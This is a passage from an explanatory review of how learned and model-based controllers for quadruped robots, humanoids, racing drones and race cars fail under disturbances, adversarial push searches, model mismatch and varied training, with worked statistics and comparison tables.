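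On the real robot, the correction reduced the average position error of the body parts from 61 to 50 millimetres in a kick. In a balancing movement that was not in the correction's training data, the error fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. These gains of 18% and 30% are useful, but they come from two movements, and considerable error remains. The tests measured how closely the robot followed a movement, not how large a disturbance would make it fall.

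### Heavy loads and narrow footholds

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that a learned walking controller can cope with conditions it wasn't trained on. The policy for the ANYmal robot had no camera or other view of the ground, but it could detect events such as a trapped foot from a history of joint and body measurements. All the simulated training ground was rigid, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble and running water.

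Lee and colleagues also strapped a 10-kilogram payload to the robot, 22.7% of its weight, which they had never simulated. They commanded it to walk in eight directions on flat ground, and it moved at about 0.4 metres per second in each, much as it did without the load. Its average heading error stayed within 10 degrees, whereas a conventional model-based controller strayed by up to about 30 degrees when walking sideways. With the payload, the learned policy could still climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, but the conventional controller could not climb any.

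In one respect, a payload is easier for a walking robot to handle than for a drone. The extra weight presses the feet down harder, so friction still allows a horizontal acceleration of up to μg, whereas a drone has to produce more thrust just to stay up. But the robot's joints have to produce more torque, and a load on its back raises its centre of mass. The policy received only a walking direction, without a target speed or position, so slowing down would not have counted as an error.

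The same controller drove two robots through four 60-minute missions without a fall in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces. This is impressive, but if falls occur at a constant rate, four hours without one are still compatible with a rate as high as one fall every 80 minutes, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Terrain that requires precise footholds leaves less room for error. In *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains*, Zhang, Rudin and colleagues (2023) trained ANYmal to cross stepping stones and beams 20 centimetres wide, at peak speeds of at least 2.5 metres per second. The policy used a height map of the terrain to place the robot's feet. In tests on the physical robot, the researchers supplied an exact map and tracked the robot with motion capture.

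The robot crossed the stones perfectly in eight of ten trials and recovered from a missed step in the other two. It crossed the beams in all five trials. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the robot can fall if its position estimate drifts by 5 centimetres. A foot aimed at the centre of a stone would then land halfway to its edge. At 2.5 metres per second, the robot covers 5 centimetres in 0.02 seconds, so a timing error that small can have the same effect.

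Their training had already included height-map shifts of up to 5 centimetres for the stones and 2.5 centimetres for the beams. Training with these errors therefore did not make the policy safe at the edge of the trained range. Zhang and colleagues do not count these falls and attribute them partly to the risky terrain. They also describe rare failures, which they could not easily explain, in which the robot stepped into empty space despite having a usable foothold.

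### Push tests against a learned search

Engineers commonly test a walking robot's balance by pushing it at random. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, asked whether such tests find the disturbances that matter. They began with a simple ANYmal policy that walked without seeing the ground. In simulation, they commanded it to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second and applied four kinds of push:

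- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a random push that changed every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength whose random direction changed every two seconds
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

The force was at most 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, enough to accelerate a 50-kilogram robot at 2 m/s². None of the four tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials.

Shi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a second policy, the attacker, which chose the pushes within the same limits. It observed the robot's state and could change the force as often as the walking policy changed its commands. Its reward at each step was

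r = −1_alive + c₁ g_z + c₂ (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ max(0, |τ_j| / τ_limit,j − 1)

The first term subtracts one point from the attacker's score for every step in which the robot has not failed. The other terms add points for tilting the robot (g_z rises as the robot tips over), shaking it, and driving its joint torques beyond their limits. These terms give the attacker feedback as it gets closer to causing a fall. The trained attacker made the robot fall every time.

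When Shi and colleagues rewarded an attacker only for lowering the walking policy's reward, the attacker made the robot follow its commands badly but did not make it fall. A test that searches for poor performance can therefore miss the most dangerous failures.

Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot. Each had five minutes with joysticks that controlled the pushes and the robot's sideways and turning speeds. Only three succeeded, taking an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. They also trained an attacker that could change its output only five times a second and could not observe the joints. It toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds on average. The volunteers had little time to practise, so the contest does not show how well an experienced tester would do.

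A simple calculation shows why random pushes are so inefficient. In 1.38 seconds, the slower attacker makes about seven choices. Suppose that each push has to point into the correct quarter of all directions. A random sequence then succeeds with a probability of

(1/4)⁷ ≈ 1 in 16,000

Even 1,000 random trials at that speed would have only a 6% chance of finding one such sequence. The standard tests could not have produced one, because their two-second pushes barely change in the time the attack takes. Zero falls in 1,000 trials suggest that random pushes of the tested kind cause a fall less than about 0.3% of the time, but they provide no such limit for pushes timed to the robot's steps.

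### Toppling a competition-proven policy

Shi and colleagues next attacked a much stronger policy, developed by Takahiro Miki and colleagues, which had served in the Subterranean Challenge and rarely failed in the field. It also used a height map of the ground. The attacker could change three kinds of input:

| Input | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded forward and sideways speed | 0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning speed | 0.5 rad/s |
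| Error in the estimated roll, pitch and heading | 3 degrees |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons |

No value could change by more than a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so going from zero to the limit took at least 0.2 seconds. Shi and colleagues also penalised the attacker's network for changing its output sharply in response to small changes in input. Without this penalty, an attacker tends to jump between extremes, which real estimation errors rarely do.

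Precisely timed forces are difficult to apply to a real robot, so the hardware test used only the commands and the attitude estimate. With attitude errors of up to 3 degrees, the real ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation. The test was stopped before the robot hit the floor, to protect it. When Shi and colleagues scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality. This does not prove that errors of 2 degrees are safe, because an attacker trained specifically for that limit might have found a better sequence.

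The robot's own state estimator can make errors of this size. Shi and colleagues compared its output with motion capture during an ordinary walk on flat indoor ground and found peak errors of almost 3 degrees. These errors tend to be larger on slippery or uneven ground and after a push.

In simulation, they also trained attackers with access to different combinations of inputs. Attackers that could change only the commands, only the attitude estimate or only the forces on the feet never toppled the robot within the limits, but attackers that could change any two of these, or all three, did. A robot can therefore pass a separate test for each kind of disturbance and still fall when two mild ones coincide.

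Shi and colleagues also used the method on a controller that was not learned. They toppled a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped that used model predictive control by changing its commands and observations within the same limits.

### Retraining on the failures

Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition policy, replacing the usual random disturbances with the attacker's in 5% of cases. They kept this share small because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious. A newly trained attacker could not topple the retrained policy, even with attitude errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the new attacks, even when an operator pushed it at the same time.

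The retrained policy tracked its commands almost as well as before. On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and loose stones, the average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second. The robot also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it quickly lost its balance under the original policy.

A search that fails to topple a robot is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because each search tends to settle on one way of toppling it and may overlook others. Shi and colleagues showed this with a simple policy they had deliberately trained without sideways pushes. The first attacker toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second attacker toppled it by pushing it to the right. A third version resisted both. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

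Random pushes in training helped less. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons, changing five times a second, could withstand a stronger attack than one trained without them, but the attacker still toppled it. Retraining that policy on the attacks further raised the force needed to topple it. Engineers can use the smallest force that topples each policy to compare how robust they are, even if none of them fell in ordinary tests.

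### Are the worst cases too rare to matter?

One objection to this kind of testing is that real disturbances are not chosen to topple the robot. A sequence that depends on a particular estimation error, command and phase of a step may almost never occur, and the competition policy's good record in the field supports this view.

Shi and colleagues answer that they kept the attacks realistic. They based the limits and rates of change on field experience, smoothed the sequences, and left out joint-sensor errors because these are negligible on modern robots. They also argue that several factors are often involved when a well-developed controller fails in practice. Since ordinary estimation errors come close to 3 degrees, they conclude that the risk of such a failure is not negligible.

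This answer shows that the individual values are plausible, but not how probable the whole sequence is. An estimation error that briefly reaches 3 degrees is far more common than one that does so at the wrong moment. But the disturbances are not independent. A slip changes the forces on a foot and can also corrupt the attitude estimate, and an operator may react by changing the command. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the risk.

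How much a rare failure matters also depends on how much the robots walk. At one fall per 10,000 hours, a laboratory with one robot would probably never see a fall. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each walking ten hours a day, would average one a day. Rarity offers even less protection against a deliberate attack. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* points out that an attacker could time a disturbance by watching the robot's stride on video, although changing the robot's estimate of its orientation would also require access to its software or sensors.

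### Failure searches and humanoid falls since 2025

Newer searches still find weaknesses of this kind. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that unbalanced two quadrupeds, Aliengo in about 2 seconds and ANYmal in about 1.5. The disturbances were periodic, possibly in time with the robot's steps. As in Shi and colleagues' study, further training under attack gradually restored performance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar learned attacker on a simulated ANYmal, and *Keep on Going* (2025) applies selective adversarial training to humanoids.

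These studies use different robots and different limits, so they do not show whether controllers have become harder to topple. Shi and colleagues' 2024 test remains the main quantitative evidence in the 2026 security survey. Random variation is still common in training. For example, *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) draws the static friction coefficient uniformly from 0.3 to 1.6.

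Humanoids face the same difficulties with two feet instead of four. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, report that even state-of-the-art humanoid controllers still fall. From experiments on hardware, they identified six main causes, which they then reproduced in simulation:

| Cause | Simulated disturbance |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 2 to 10 times the noise used in training |
| Outside force | Sudden change in body speed of up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways |
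| Foot slip | Standing foot suddenly moves at 1 m/s |
| Trip | Unfamiliar terrain and obstacles up to 15 cm high |
| Delay | Up to 200 milliseconds between observation and action |
| Model mismatch | Joint stiffness and damping between 0.2 and 3 times normal, and centre of mass shifted by 10 cm |

Meng and colleagues found that these causes rarely occur alone. A foot may slip during a control delay, or a push may coincide with a drifting sensor. They therefore combined one to three causes in each simulated run, based on how often they had seen those causes together. Their experience with a different type of robot supports Shi and colleagues' argument about combinations. But Meng and colleagues chose large disturbances to produce falls, so their simulations do not show how small a combination could cause one.

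Humanoids that imitate human movements have an additional problem, because their reference trajectory keeps advancing whatever happens to the robot. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) warns that frequent changes of contact can amplify errors in the control loop until the robot becomes unstable. *StableMimic* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fallen robot can be in a position that its training never covered, while the reference is already several steps ahead. A policy trained only to follow the reference may then try to reach it with fast, sweeping arm and leg movements, which can damage the robot or injure people nearby.

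Success on one surface is also a poor predictor of success on another. In simulations reported in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), an earlier policy for getting up after a fall succeeded in 99.4% of trials on flat ground, but only 23.2% on uneven ground and 10.2% on wavy ground.

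## Do learned controllers fail more often than model-based ones?

Most of the experiments so far tested only one kind of controller, learned or model-based, so comparing crash rates across them would be misleading. The few studies that tested both kinds on the same task got conflicting results. On a racetrack, a learned policy crashed less often than two model-based controllers. In another simulation, a learned policy trained without motor lag did far worse than a simple feedback law. These results depend mainly on the objective designers gave each controller and the errors they prepared it for.

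### Three controllers on one racetrack

Song and colleagues compared three ways of flying a seven-gate track as fast as possible. In the first, trajectory tracking, a solver takes hours to compute a time-optimal trajectory before the flight. Model predictive control then steers the drone to reach each point on that trajectory at the planned time.

The second, contouring control, also has a reference path but chooses the timing in flight. At each step it finds the commands that minimise

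J = Σ (q e_k² + r ω_k²) − ρ θ_N

Here e_k is the predicted distance from the path at step k, ω_k is the rotation rate, and θ_N is the distance covered along the path by the end of the prediction. The weights q, r and ρ set the importance of accuracy, smooth rotation and speed. As *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) explains, the path only has to be smooth, so the planner does not need to work out how fast the drone can fly each part of it.

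The third controller is the reinforcement-learning policy mentioned earlier, which has no reference trajectory or path. Its reward at each step is

r_k = ‖g − p_{k−1}‖ − ‖g − p_k‖ − 0.01 ‖ω_k‖

where g is the centre of the next gate and p_k the drone's position. The policy earns points for every metre it gains on the gate. It also loses 10 points for a collision and gains 10 for finishing.

Song and colleagues designed all three controllers with the same simple model of the drone, which they call the nominal model. They then tested the controllers on that model, in a more realistic simulator that used blade-element theory, and on a real drone. Each simulated test had 50 random starting positions and a delay of 40 milliseconds.

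| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The percentages are success rates, and the times are average lap times. Even the nominal test included some mismatch, because Song and colleagues randomly varied the drone's thrust and drag. Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps in that test but completed only 22 of its 50 runs.

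Both model-based methods had flown the real track reliably at lower speeds. Trajectory tracking, which failed every time without spare thrust, succeeded on every flight when Foehn and colleagues planned the trajectory with a lower thrust limit than the drone could deliver. The lap time was 6.12 seconds, 14% longer than the learned policy's. An earlier, more cautious contouring controller averaged 5.8 seconds, 8% longer than the learned policy.

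### The objective matters more than the optimiser

Song and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out why the learned policy did better. In the first, they trained a policy to follow the time-optimal trajectory, using the same cost function as the model predictive controller. On the nominal model, both flew the track in about 4.9 seconds, but the policy had a higher average tracking cost. On the realistic model, both failed, though the model predictive controller still tracked the trajectory more closely. Reinforcement learning was therefore no better than model predictive control at following the trajectory, and no more robust.

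The second experiment used the same learning algorithm with two different objectives and no domain randomisation. The policy rewarded for tracking the trajectory failed on the realistic model, but the one rewarded for progress towards the gates passed every gate and kept its lap times low.

A reference with fixed timing is part of the problem, because it keeps moving when the drone falls behind. Suppose a drone has 10% less acceleration than the plan assumes. In the point-mass formula for minimum-time flight, time is proportional to 1/√A, where A is the available acceleration, so each manoeuvre takes about 5% longer. After a five-second lap, the drone is about 0.27 seconds late. At 15 metres per second, its reference is about 4 metres ahead and may already have passed the next gate. The quickest way to reduce the tracking error is to cut the corner, even if that means missing the gate or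 hitting its frame.

The gate-progress policy can fly the rest of the track more slowly or on a different line. It also passed closer to the centres of the gates. Song and colleagues found that the policy's learned estimate of its future reward was low near the gates' edges. The tracking cost doesn't account for the edges, since it depends only on the distance from the reference. The policy probably learned to keep this margin from collisions during training, when random variation in its commands would sometimes have turned a close pass into a crash.

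These experiments support Song and colleagues' view that the objective explains much of the learned policy's advantage. Contouring control, which has a fixed path but free timing, fits the same pattern because its success rates fell between those of the other two. But a better objective is not enough on its own. In Swift's simulated comparison, two learned policies without a planned path also failed when flying with realistic estimation errors. Song and colleagues avoided most such errors by using motion capture.

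### How fair was the race?

The learned policy had some help that the model-based controllers lacked. For real flights, Song and colleagues trained it with the real drone's measured delay and with randomly varied thrust and drag, the same two quantities they varied in the nominal test. The time-optimal trajectory did not account for any of these. The experiment with two objectives is better evidence because neither policy was trained with domain randomisation.

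The model-based controllers had other advantages. An expert tuned the contouring controller by hand at the real track, whereas the learned policy flew there without further training. This tuning may be why contouring control succeeded more often on the real drone than in the realistic simulator.

Song and colleagues do not report how many real flights their success rates cover, but a rate of exactly 85% requires at least 20. If each controller flew 20 times, the learned policy succeeded 17 times and the contouring controller 10 times. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 4% of such comparisons.

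A learned policy also flew on a much more powerful drone, with a maximum thrust of 12 times its weight. It completed all 15 laps, in five flights of three laps each. In one flight, an old battery caused a large drop in voltage, and the policy finished with a slower lap. Time-optimal tracking crashed on this track, and contouring control could not pass all the gates even after long tuning. At the 95% confidence level, five flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% per flight.

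Contouring control has since improved. Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) point out in *MPCC++* that the earlier version included the gates only in its cost function, so the optimiser could accept a higher risk of collision in exchange for speed. They instead confined the drone to a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate. They also added a residual model fitted to real flights and used a search algorithm to find the controller settings that gave the shortest lap time.

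Krinner and colleagues report a 100% success rate in simulation and on the real drone, at speeds above 80 kilometres per hour, with lap times similar to those of the best learned policy. The low success rates in the 2023 comparison were therefore not a limit of model-based control in general. Their controller also guarantees recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimiser can find a plan inside the tunnel now, it can find one at the next step too. Every plan ends on a lap that the model predicts the drone can repeat indefinitely, so the guarantee depends on how closely the model matches the real drone.

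### Equal tuning and equal information

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, argue that many comparisons are set up in ways that favour learned controllers. They examined four earlier studies that compared reinforcement learning with a geometric controller, which combines a position loop like the one in the derivation with an attitude loop that works at any tilt. In all four, researchers had trained the policy to maximise a reward but had not tuned the geometric controller for the same reward. The geometric controllers were also not set up for the test trajectories and lacked some or all of the feedforward information about where the reference was going.

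Kunapuli and colleagues corrected these differences in simulation. They trained a neural network on 200 million time steps and chose the geometric controller's eight gains by automatic search. The training and the search used the same reward and the same kind of curved trajectories, and both controllers received the next ten points of the reference. Each controller then flew 1,000 trials, starting up to half a metre from the reference along each axis.

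On a plain quadrotor, the learned policy had an average position error of 0.119 metres, compared with 0.158 for the geometric controller. On a quadrotor with a rigid arm, where the tip of the arm had to follow the trajectory, the errors were 0.118 and 0.136 metres. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller earned the higher reward. Their figures support this only for the quadrotor with the arm, where the difference was about 1%. On the plain quadrotor, the policy earned the higher reward, 14.2 out of 15 compared with 13.4.

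The policy removed the initial error faster than the geometric controller, but it left a small offset, while the geometric controller's error shrank to zero. The policy therefore does better in short trials and the geometric controller in long ones. Because the geometric controller has no integral term, it keeps its advantage in long trials only if its model is accurate.

Kunapuli and colleagues showed the value of a fast response by having the drone with the arm catch a ball. When the drone had 1.09 seconds to reach the ball, the learned policy caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37%. With 1.99 seconds, the policy caught 99% and the geometric controller caught 97%.

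Unequal tuning more than doubled the policy's apparent lead on the drone with the arm. With hand-tuned gains, the geometric controller's error rose from 0.136 to 0.167 metres. The policy depended even more on information about the upcoming trajectory, without which its error more than tripled, to 0.406 metres.

### When the drone differs from the training model

Kunapuli and colleagues also tested both controllers on simulated quadrotors that differed from the ones used for training and tuning:

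| Test condition | Learned policy, position error (m) | Geometric controller, position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Same drone as in training | 0.119 | 0.158 |
| Mass, inertia and thrust varied within a 20% range | 0.124 | 0.163 |
| Motor lag and limits, absent in training | 0.856 | 0.234 |
| Motor lag and limits, included in training | 0.164 | 0.183 |

Changing the drone's mass, inertia and thrust hardly affected either controller's average position error, although both earned less reward. Errors varied much more between flights for the geometric controller (a standard deviation of 0.20 metres) than for the learned policy (0.07 metres), so some of the geometric controller's flights were much worse than its average.

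Adding motor lag and limits had a much larger effect. The policy's error rose sevenfold, while the geometric controller's rose by about half. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to switch its commands between extremes, which works only if the motors respond instantly. Training the policy with realistic motors removed most of the added error and made it slightly more accurate than the geometric controller again. A learned policy can cope with different values of a known parameter and still fail when its simulator leaves out a physical effect. The geometric controller is less vulnerable because it has too few adjustable parameters for tuning to exploit such an omission.

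The policy also lost more accuracy than the geometric controller when the test differed from the task it was optimised for. Kunapuli and colleagues optimised a second pair of controllers for the drone with the arm, only for reaching and holding a fixed position, then tested them on moving trajectories. The policy's error was 0.172 metres, 47% higher than that of the policy trained on such trajectories. The geometric controller's error was 0.153 metres, 12% higher than that of its trajectory-optimised version.

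This study does not show which controller would crash more often, because it reports errors and rewards for simulated drones in open air.

### A learned planner with conventional steering

Murdoch, Jordaan and Schoeman (2023), in *Partial End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Robustness Against Modelling Error in Autonomous Racing*, found an advantage in keeping a reference path. They trained two kinds of policy to drive simulated small race cars, with the same reward for progress along the track. One commanded steering and acceleration directly. The other chose a speed and a position across the track two metres ahead, and software drew a smooth path to that position for conventional controllers to follow.

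Murdoch and colleagues trained both kinds on a surface with a friction coefficient of about 1.05, without domain randomisation. They then lowered it to 0.5, a typical value for wet asphalt. The table gives the percentage of laps completed without a crash:

| Track | Direct commands, training surface | Direct commands, wet | Learned planner, training surface | Learned planner, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
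| Porto | 99% | 55% | 100% | 87% |
| Barcelona | 80% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Monaco | 79% | 11% | 100% | 81% |

The planner also performed better with unexpected loads and different tyres. Part of its advantage comes from the track map, which kept its planned paths within the track's boundaries. The other policy had to learn to stay on the track, and on the two longer circuits it crashed in about a fifth of its laps even on the training surface. Porto is the fairest comparison because both policies were almost perfect there before the friction changed. The friction tests used only one trained policy of each kind per track, and Murdoch and colleagues did not test real cars.

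This result is compatible with the drone-racing experiments. The planner draws a new path from the car's current position at every step, so its reference cannot get ahead of the car as a precomputed trajectory can. The successful drone policy commanded only thrust and rotation rates, and a faster conventional controller ran the motors. In both cases, the learned part determined where the vehicle should go, while conventional feedback made the fastest corrections.

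### Adding a network to a stable controller

Other hybrids try to prove that the learned part cannot make the robot unstable. Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, add a network Q to a conventional position controller:

a = K_x (x_ref − x) + K_v (v_ref − v) + a_ref + Q(ξ − ξ̂, ξ_ref)

Here a is the commanded acceleration, ξ is the drone's measured state, ξ̂ is the state that a model predicted one step earlier, and ξ_ref contains future states of the reference. The first input is zero if the drone moves exactly as predicted. If a gust pushes the drone, the network receives the difference between the measured and predicted states and can add a correction.

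The proof relies on a property called contraction. A system is contracting if two copies that start in different states but receive the same inputs approach each other exponentially:

|x¹_t − x²_t| ≤ β αᵗ |x¹_0 − x²_0|, with α < 1

The architecture has this property whatever weights the network learns. If the model is exact, the prediction error contains only the outside disturbance, which does not depend on the controller's commands. The network then adds a limited extra command to a feedback loop that is already stable, so the tracking error stays bounded.

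The guarantee is weaker when the model is wrong. If the drone is heavier than the model assumes, the prediction error also depends on the commands, including the network's own. This creates a new feedback loop that can destabilise the drone. Pries and Ryll say the proof then requires a limit on how steeply the network's output can change, and refer to other work for the details. The basic controller must also be stable, and it may not be once saturation has removed its control authority. Even if the error is bounded, it can still be large enough for the drone to hit a wall.

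Pries and Ryll compared crash rates on 30 simulated trajectories:

| Change | Conventional feedback | Model predictive control | Feedback with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more drag | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% less mass | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% more mass | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Outside force of 15 newtons | 7% | 27% | 3% |

Most of these differences amount to one to three crashes, and a controller that didn't crash in 30 flights could still have a true crash rate of almost 10%. Only the gap between 27% and 3% is hard to attribute to chance. That gap also reflects unequal preparation, because the network had trained with random forces of up to 20 newtons, while the model predictive controller's model included no outside force.

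In one example with the 15-newton force, the model predictive controller's solver failed to find a solution and the drone became unstable, while the conventional controller recovered after the force stopped. But on a vertical loop that needed more thrust than the motors could deliver, the conventional controller's average error was 5.47 metres, compared with 1.06 for model predictive control and 1.19 for the controller with the network. A comparison's result can therefore depend on which model-based controller the researchers choose. On a real drone in strong wind, the controller with the network deviated least, but Pries and Ryll report only one such test.

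### Correcting a learned policy with an optimiser

Ghezzi, Reiter and colleagues, in *Rollout Then Optimize*, use a learned policy as the first guess for model predictive control:

1. The software simulates what the drone would do under the policy for the next 0.8 seconds.
2. It approximates the dynamics and the cost around this simulated flight with simpler functions.
3. It makes one Newton step, a single calculated correction towards the best commands, instead of repeating the calculation until the answer stops changing.
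4. The drone carries out the first corrected command, and the process starts again 0.02 seconds later.

They prove that if the policy's commands always stay within ε of the optimal ones, the cost after the correction is within Cε² of the optimum. Halving the policy's error therefore reduces this bound to a quarter. The constant C can be very large, however, because it grows with the square of

G = (Lᴺ − 1) / (L − 1)

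where N is the number of steps and L limits how much a small difference in state or command can grow in one step. For 40 steps, G is 40 when L is 1 and 121 when L is 1.05, which makes C about nine times larger.

The proof assumes an exact model, a first guess close to the optimum, exact second derivatives, and a policy that already obeys every constraint. The experiment instead used approximate second derivatives, for which the quadratic improvement no longer holds, and the policy exceeded its speed limit in all three simulated flights.

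The correction still worked well, lowering the average tracking cost from 0.196 to 0.122, compared with 0.101 for full model predictive control. But when Ghezzi and colleagues started the single Newton step from the optimiser's previous solution, without the learned policy, the average cost was 0.119. Most of the improvement therefore came from the optimiser. The learned first guess added little in this test, reducing the average penalty for breaking constraints from 0.024 to 0.020.

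The three flights differed only in the drone's starting position, so they do not show how well the method works with a payload, wind or weak motors. The correction can fix a policy's mistakes only to the extent that the optimiser's model, including its thrust limit, is accurate.

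## Can varied training or adaptation in use prevent these failures?

Engineers can prepare a controller for unfamiliar dynamics by training one fixed policy on many versions of the robot, so that it tolerates all of them. Alternatively, they can build a controller that estimates the robot's current dynamics and adjusts its commands to match.

Let θ stand for the robot's mass, thrust, drag and other parameters, and J(π, θ) for the expected reward of a policy π on that robot. Domain randomisation looks for the single policy with the best average reward over all θ. A controller that knew θ could use the best policy for each robot, and its average can never be lower:

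max_π E[J(π, θ)] ≤ E[max_π J(π, θ)]

The difference between the two sides is the performance lost by not knowing θ. An adaptive controller is meant to recover this loss by estimating θ, but that takes time and data, and a wrong estimate can cause errors that a fixed policy would not have made.

Braking shows why varied training slows a fixed policy. A policy that cannot tell how strong its motors are has to brake early enough for the weakest drone in its training range. If training varies the available deceleration by 10% either way, that drone has 90% of the nominal braking force, and if training varies it by 30%, the drone has 70%. Average speed over a fixed distance grows with the square root of the acceleration, so widening the range from 10% to 30% reduces speed by about 12% (√(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.88).

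### One racing network for two drones

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on two real racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and the other with 5-inch. The smaller drone has about half as much thrust for its weight as the larger one and turns less than half as strongly in pitch. For each drone, they trained networks while varying every parameter of the drone by 0, 10, 20 or 30%. They also trained a general network on ranges wide enough to include both drones. All the networks commanded the motors directly.

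Each network flew a seven-gate figure-eight three times for 12 seconds, with a full battery on the first flight and a nearly empty one on the last. The table gives averages over the three flights:

| Variation in training | 3-inch drone: speed (m/s) | Gates passed | 5-inch drone: speed (m/s) | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 6 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 39 | 8.7 | 46 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 35 | 8.1 | 48 |
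| 30% | 6.4 | 37 | 7.0 | 42 |
| General network | 6.4 | 31 | 7.8 | 46 |

The networks trained without variation were the fastest of the specialised ones in simulation and crashed in at most 2% of 1,000 simulated runs, but on the real drones they soon missed the gates. Simulated crash rates were therefore almost useless for predicting this failure. Raising the variation in training from 10% to 30% lowered real speed by 10% on the smaller drone and 19% on the larger one. The braking estimate of 12% is similar in size, although the training varied many parameters besides thrust.

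A wider training range did not always make a network slower. On the 5-inch drone, the general network passed more gates than the network trained with 30% variation, but on the 3-inch drone it passed the fewest of all the networks that transferred. The smaller drone's pitch response lay at the bottom of the general network's training range, which may explain the poor result. Networks specialised for one drone crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated runs on the other.

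Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the network information about the drone it was flying, by adding the drone's recent states, recent commands or even true parameters to the network's inputs. None of these clearly improved the reward. By the inequality above, extra information cannot lower the best attainable reward, so the training method was probably the obstacle. The researchers suggest longer training or a different way of presenting the parameters.

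### How much variation is enough?

Training without any variation has also proved risky on a bicycle robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained without randomisation survived 95% of runs in one simulated test, slightly more than either of two policies trained with it. On the physical bicycle, however, policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and immediate falls.

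Too much variation in training also makes a controller less accurate. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges of training variation for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The choice of ranges hardly affected sideways and turning speeds, so a range that suits one movement may matter little for another.

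A policy's training score can be a misleading guide to how well it handles varied conditions. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced an upright pendulum. A policy trained with 10% variation in parameters earned less reward during training than one trained on fixed parameters (398 against 428). In 1,000 test runs with varied parameters, it earned more (643 against 440). The test favoured this policy because it had been trained with such variation.

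Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, compared ways of varying training for a one-eighth-scale race car on a track 17 metres long and 1 metre wide. During training they multiplied the car's parameters by random factors with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%. For one set of policies they varied only tyre friction, and for the other they also varied the remaining parameters, including mass, inertia and weight distribution. The car drove 20 laps with each policy.

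As Czechmanowski and colleagues varied friction more in training, the car drove slower laps but strayed less beyond the track's edges. Varying all the parameters made it slower still, and it left the track more than when only friction varied. They explain that the policy had no memory from which to infer the car's dynamics, so it had to drive in a way that would work for every car it had trained on. They chose to vary only friction, by 2%, and the car then averaged 5.77 seconds a lap, compared with 5.80 for model predictive control and 5.94 for an expert human driver.

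Czechmanowski and colleagues fitted their model to 36 minutes of driving. When they left the steering and motor delay out of the simulator, the average lap time rose 18% to 6.79 seconds, and the car started its steering movements too late. They conclude that randomisation cannot fully make up for an inaccurate model.

Engineers therefore usually measure the robot first and vary only what remains uncertain, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends for fast or precise tasks. The drone-racing policies in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follow this pattern. Their training varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10%, mass by 5%, and the control delay by up to 40 milliseconds.

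In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) use the amount of randomisation a policy needs as a measure of how accurate the model is. Their measured model of the Crazyflie Brushless, a small quadrotor, predicted real flight well for about 200 milliseconds. After that, small uncertainties added up, and errors in the position of the centre of gravity had a particularly large effect. Even after careful measurement, there are still uncertain parameters to vary in training.

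### Raising the gains instead

Raising the gains of a conventional controller also reduces the steady error, e = d/K_p, but makes the motors react more strongly to noise.

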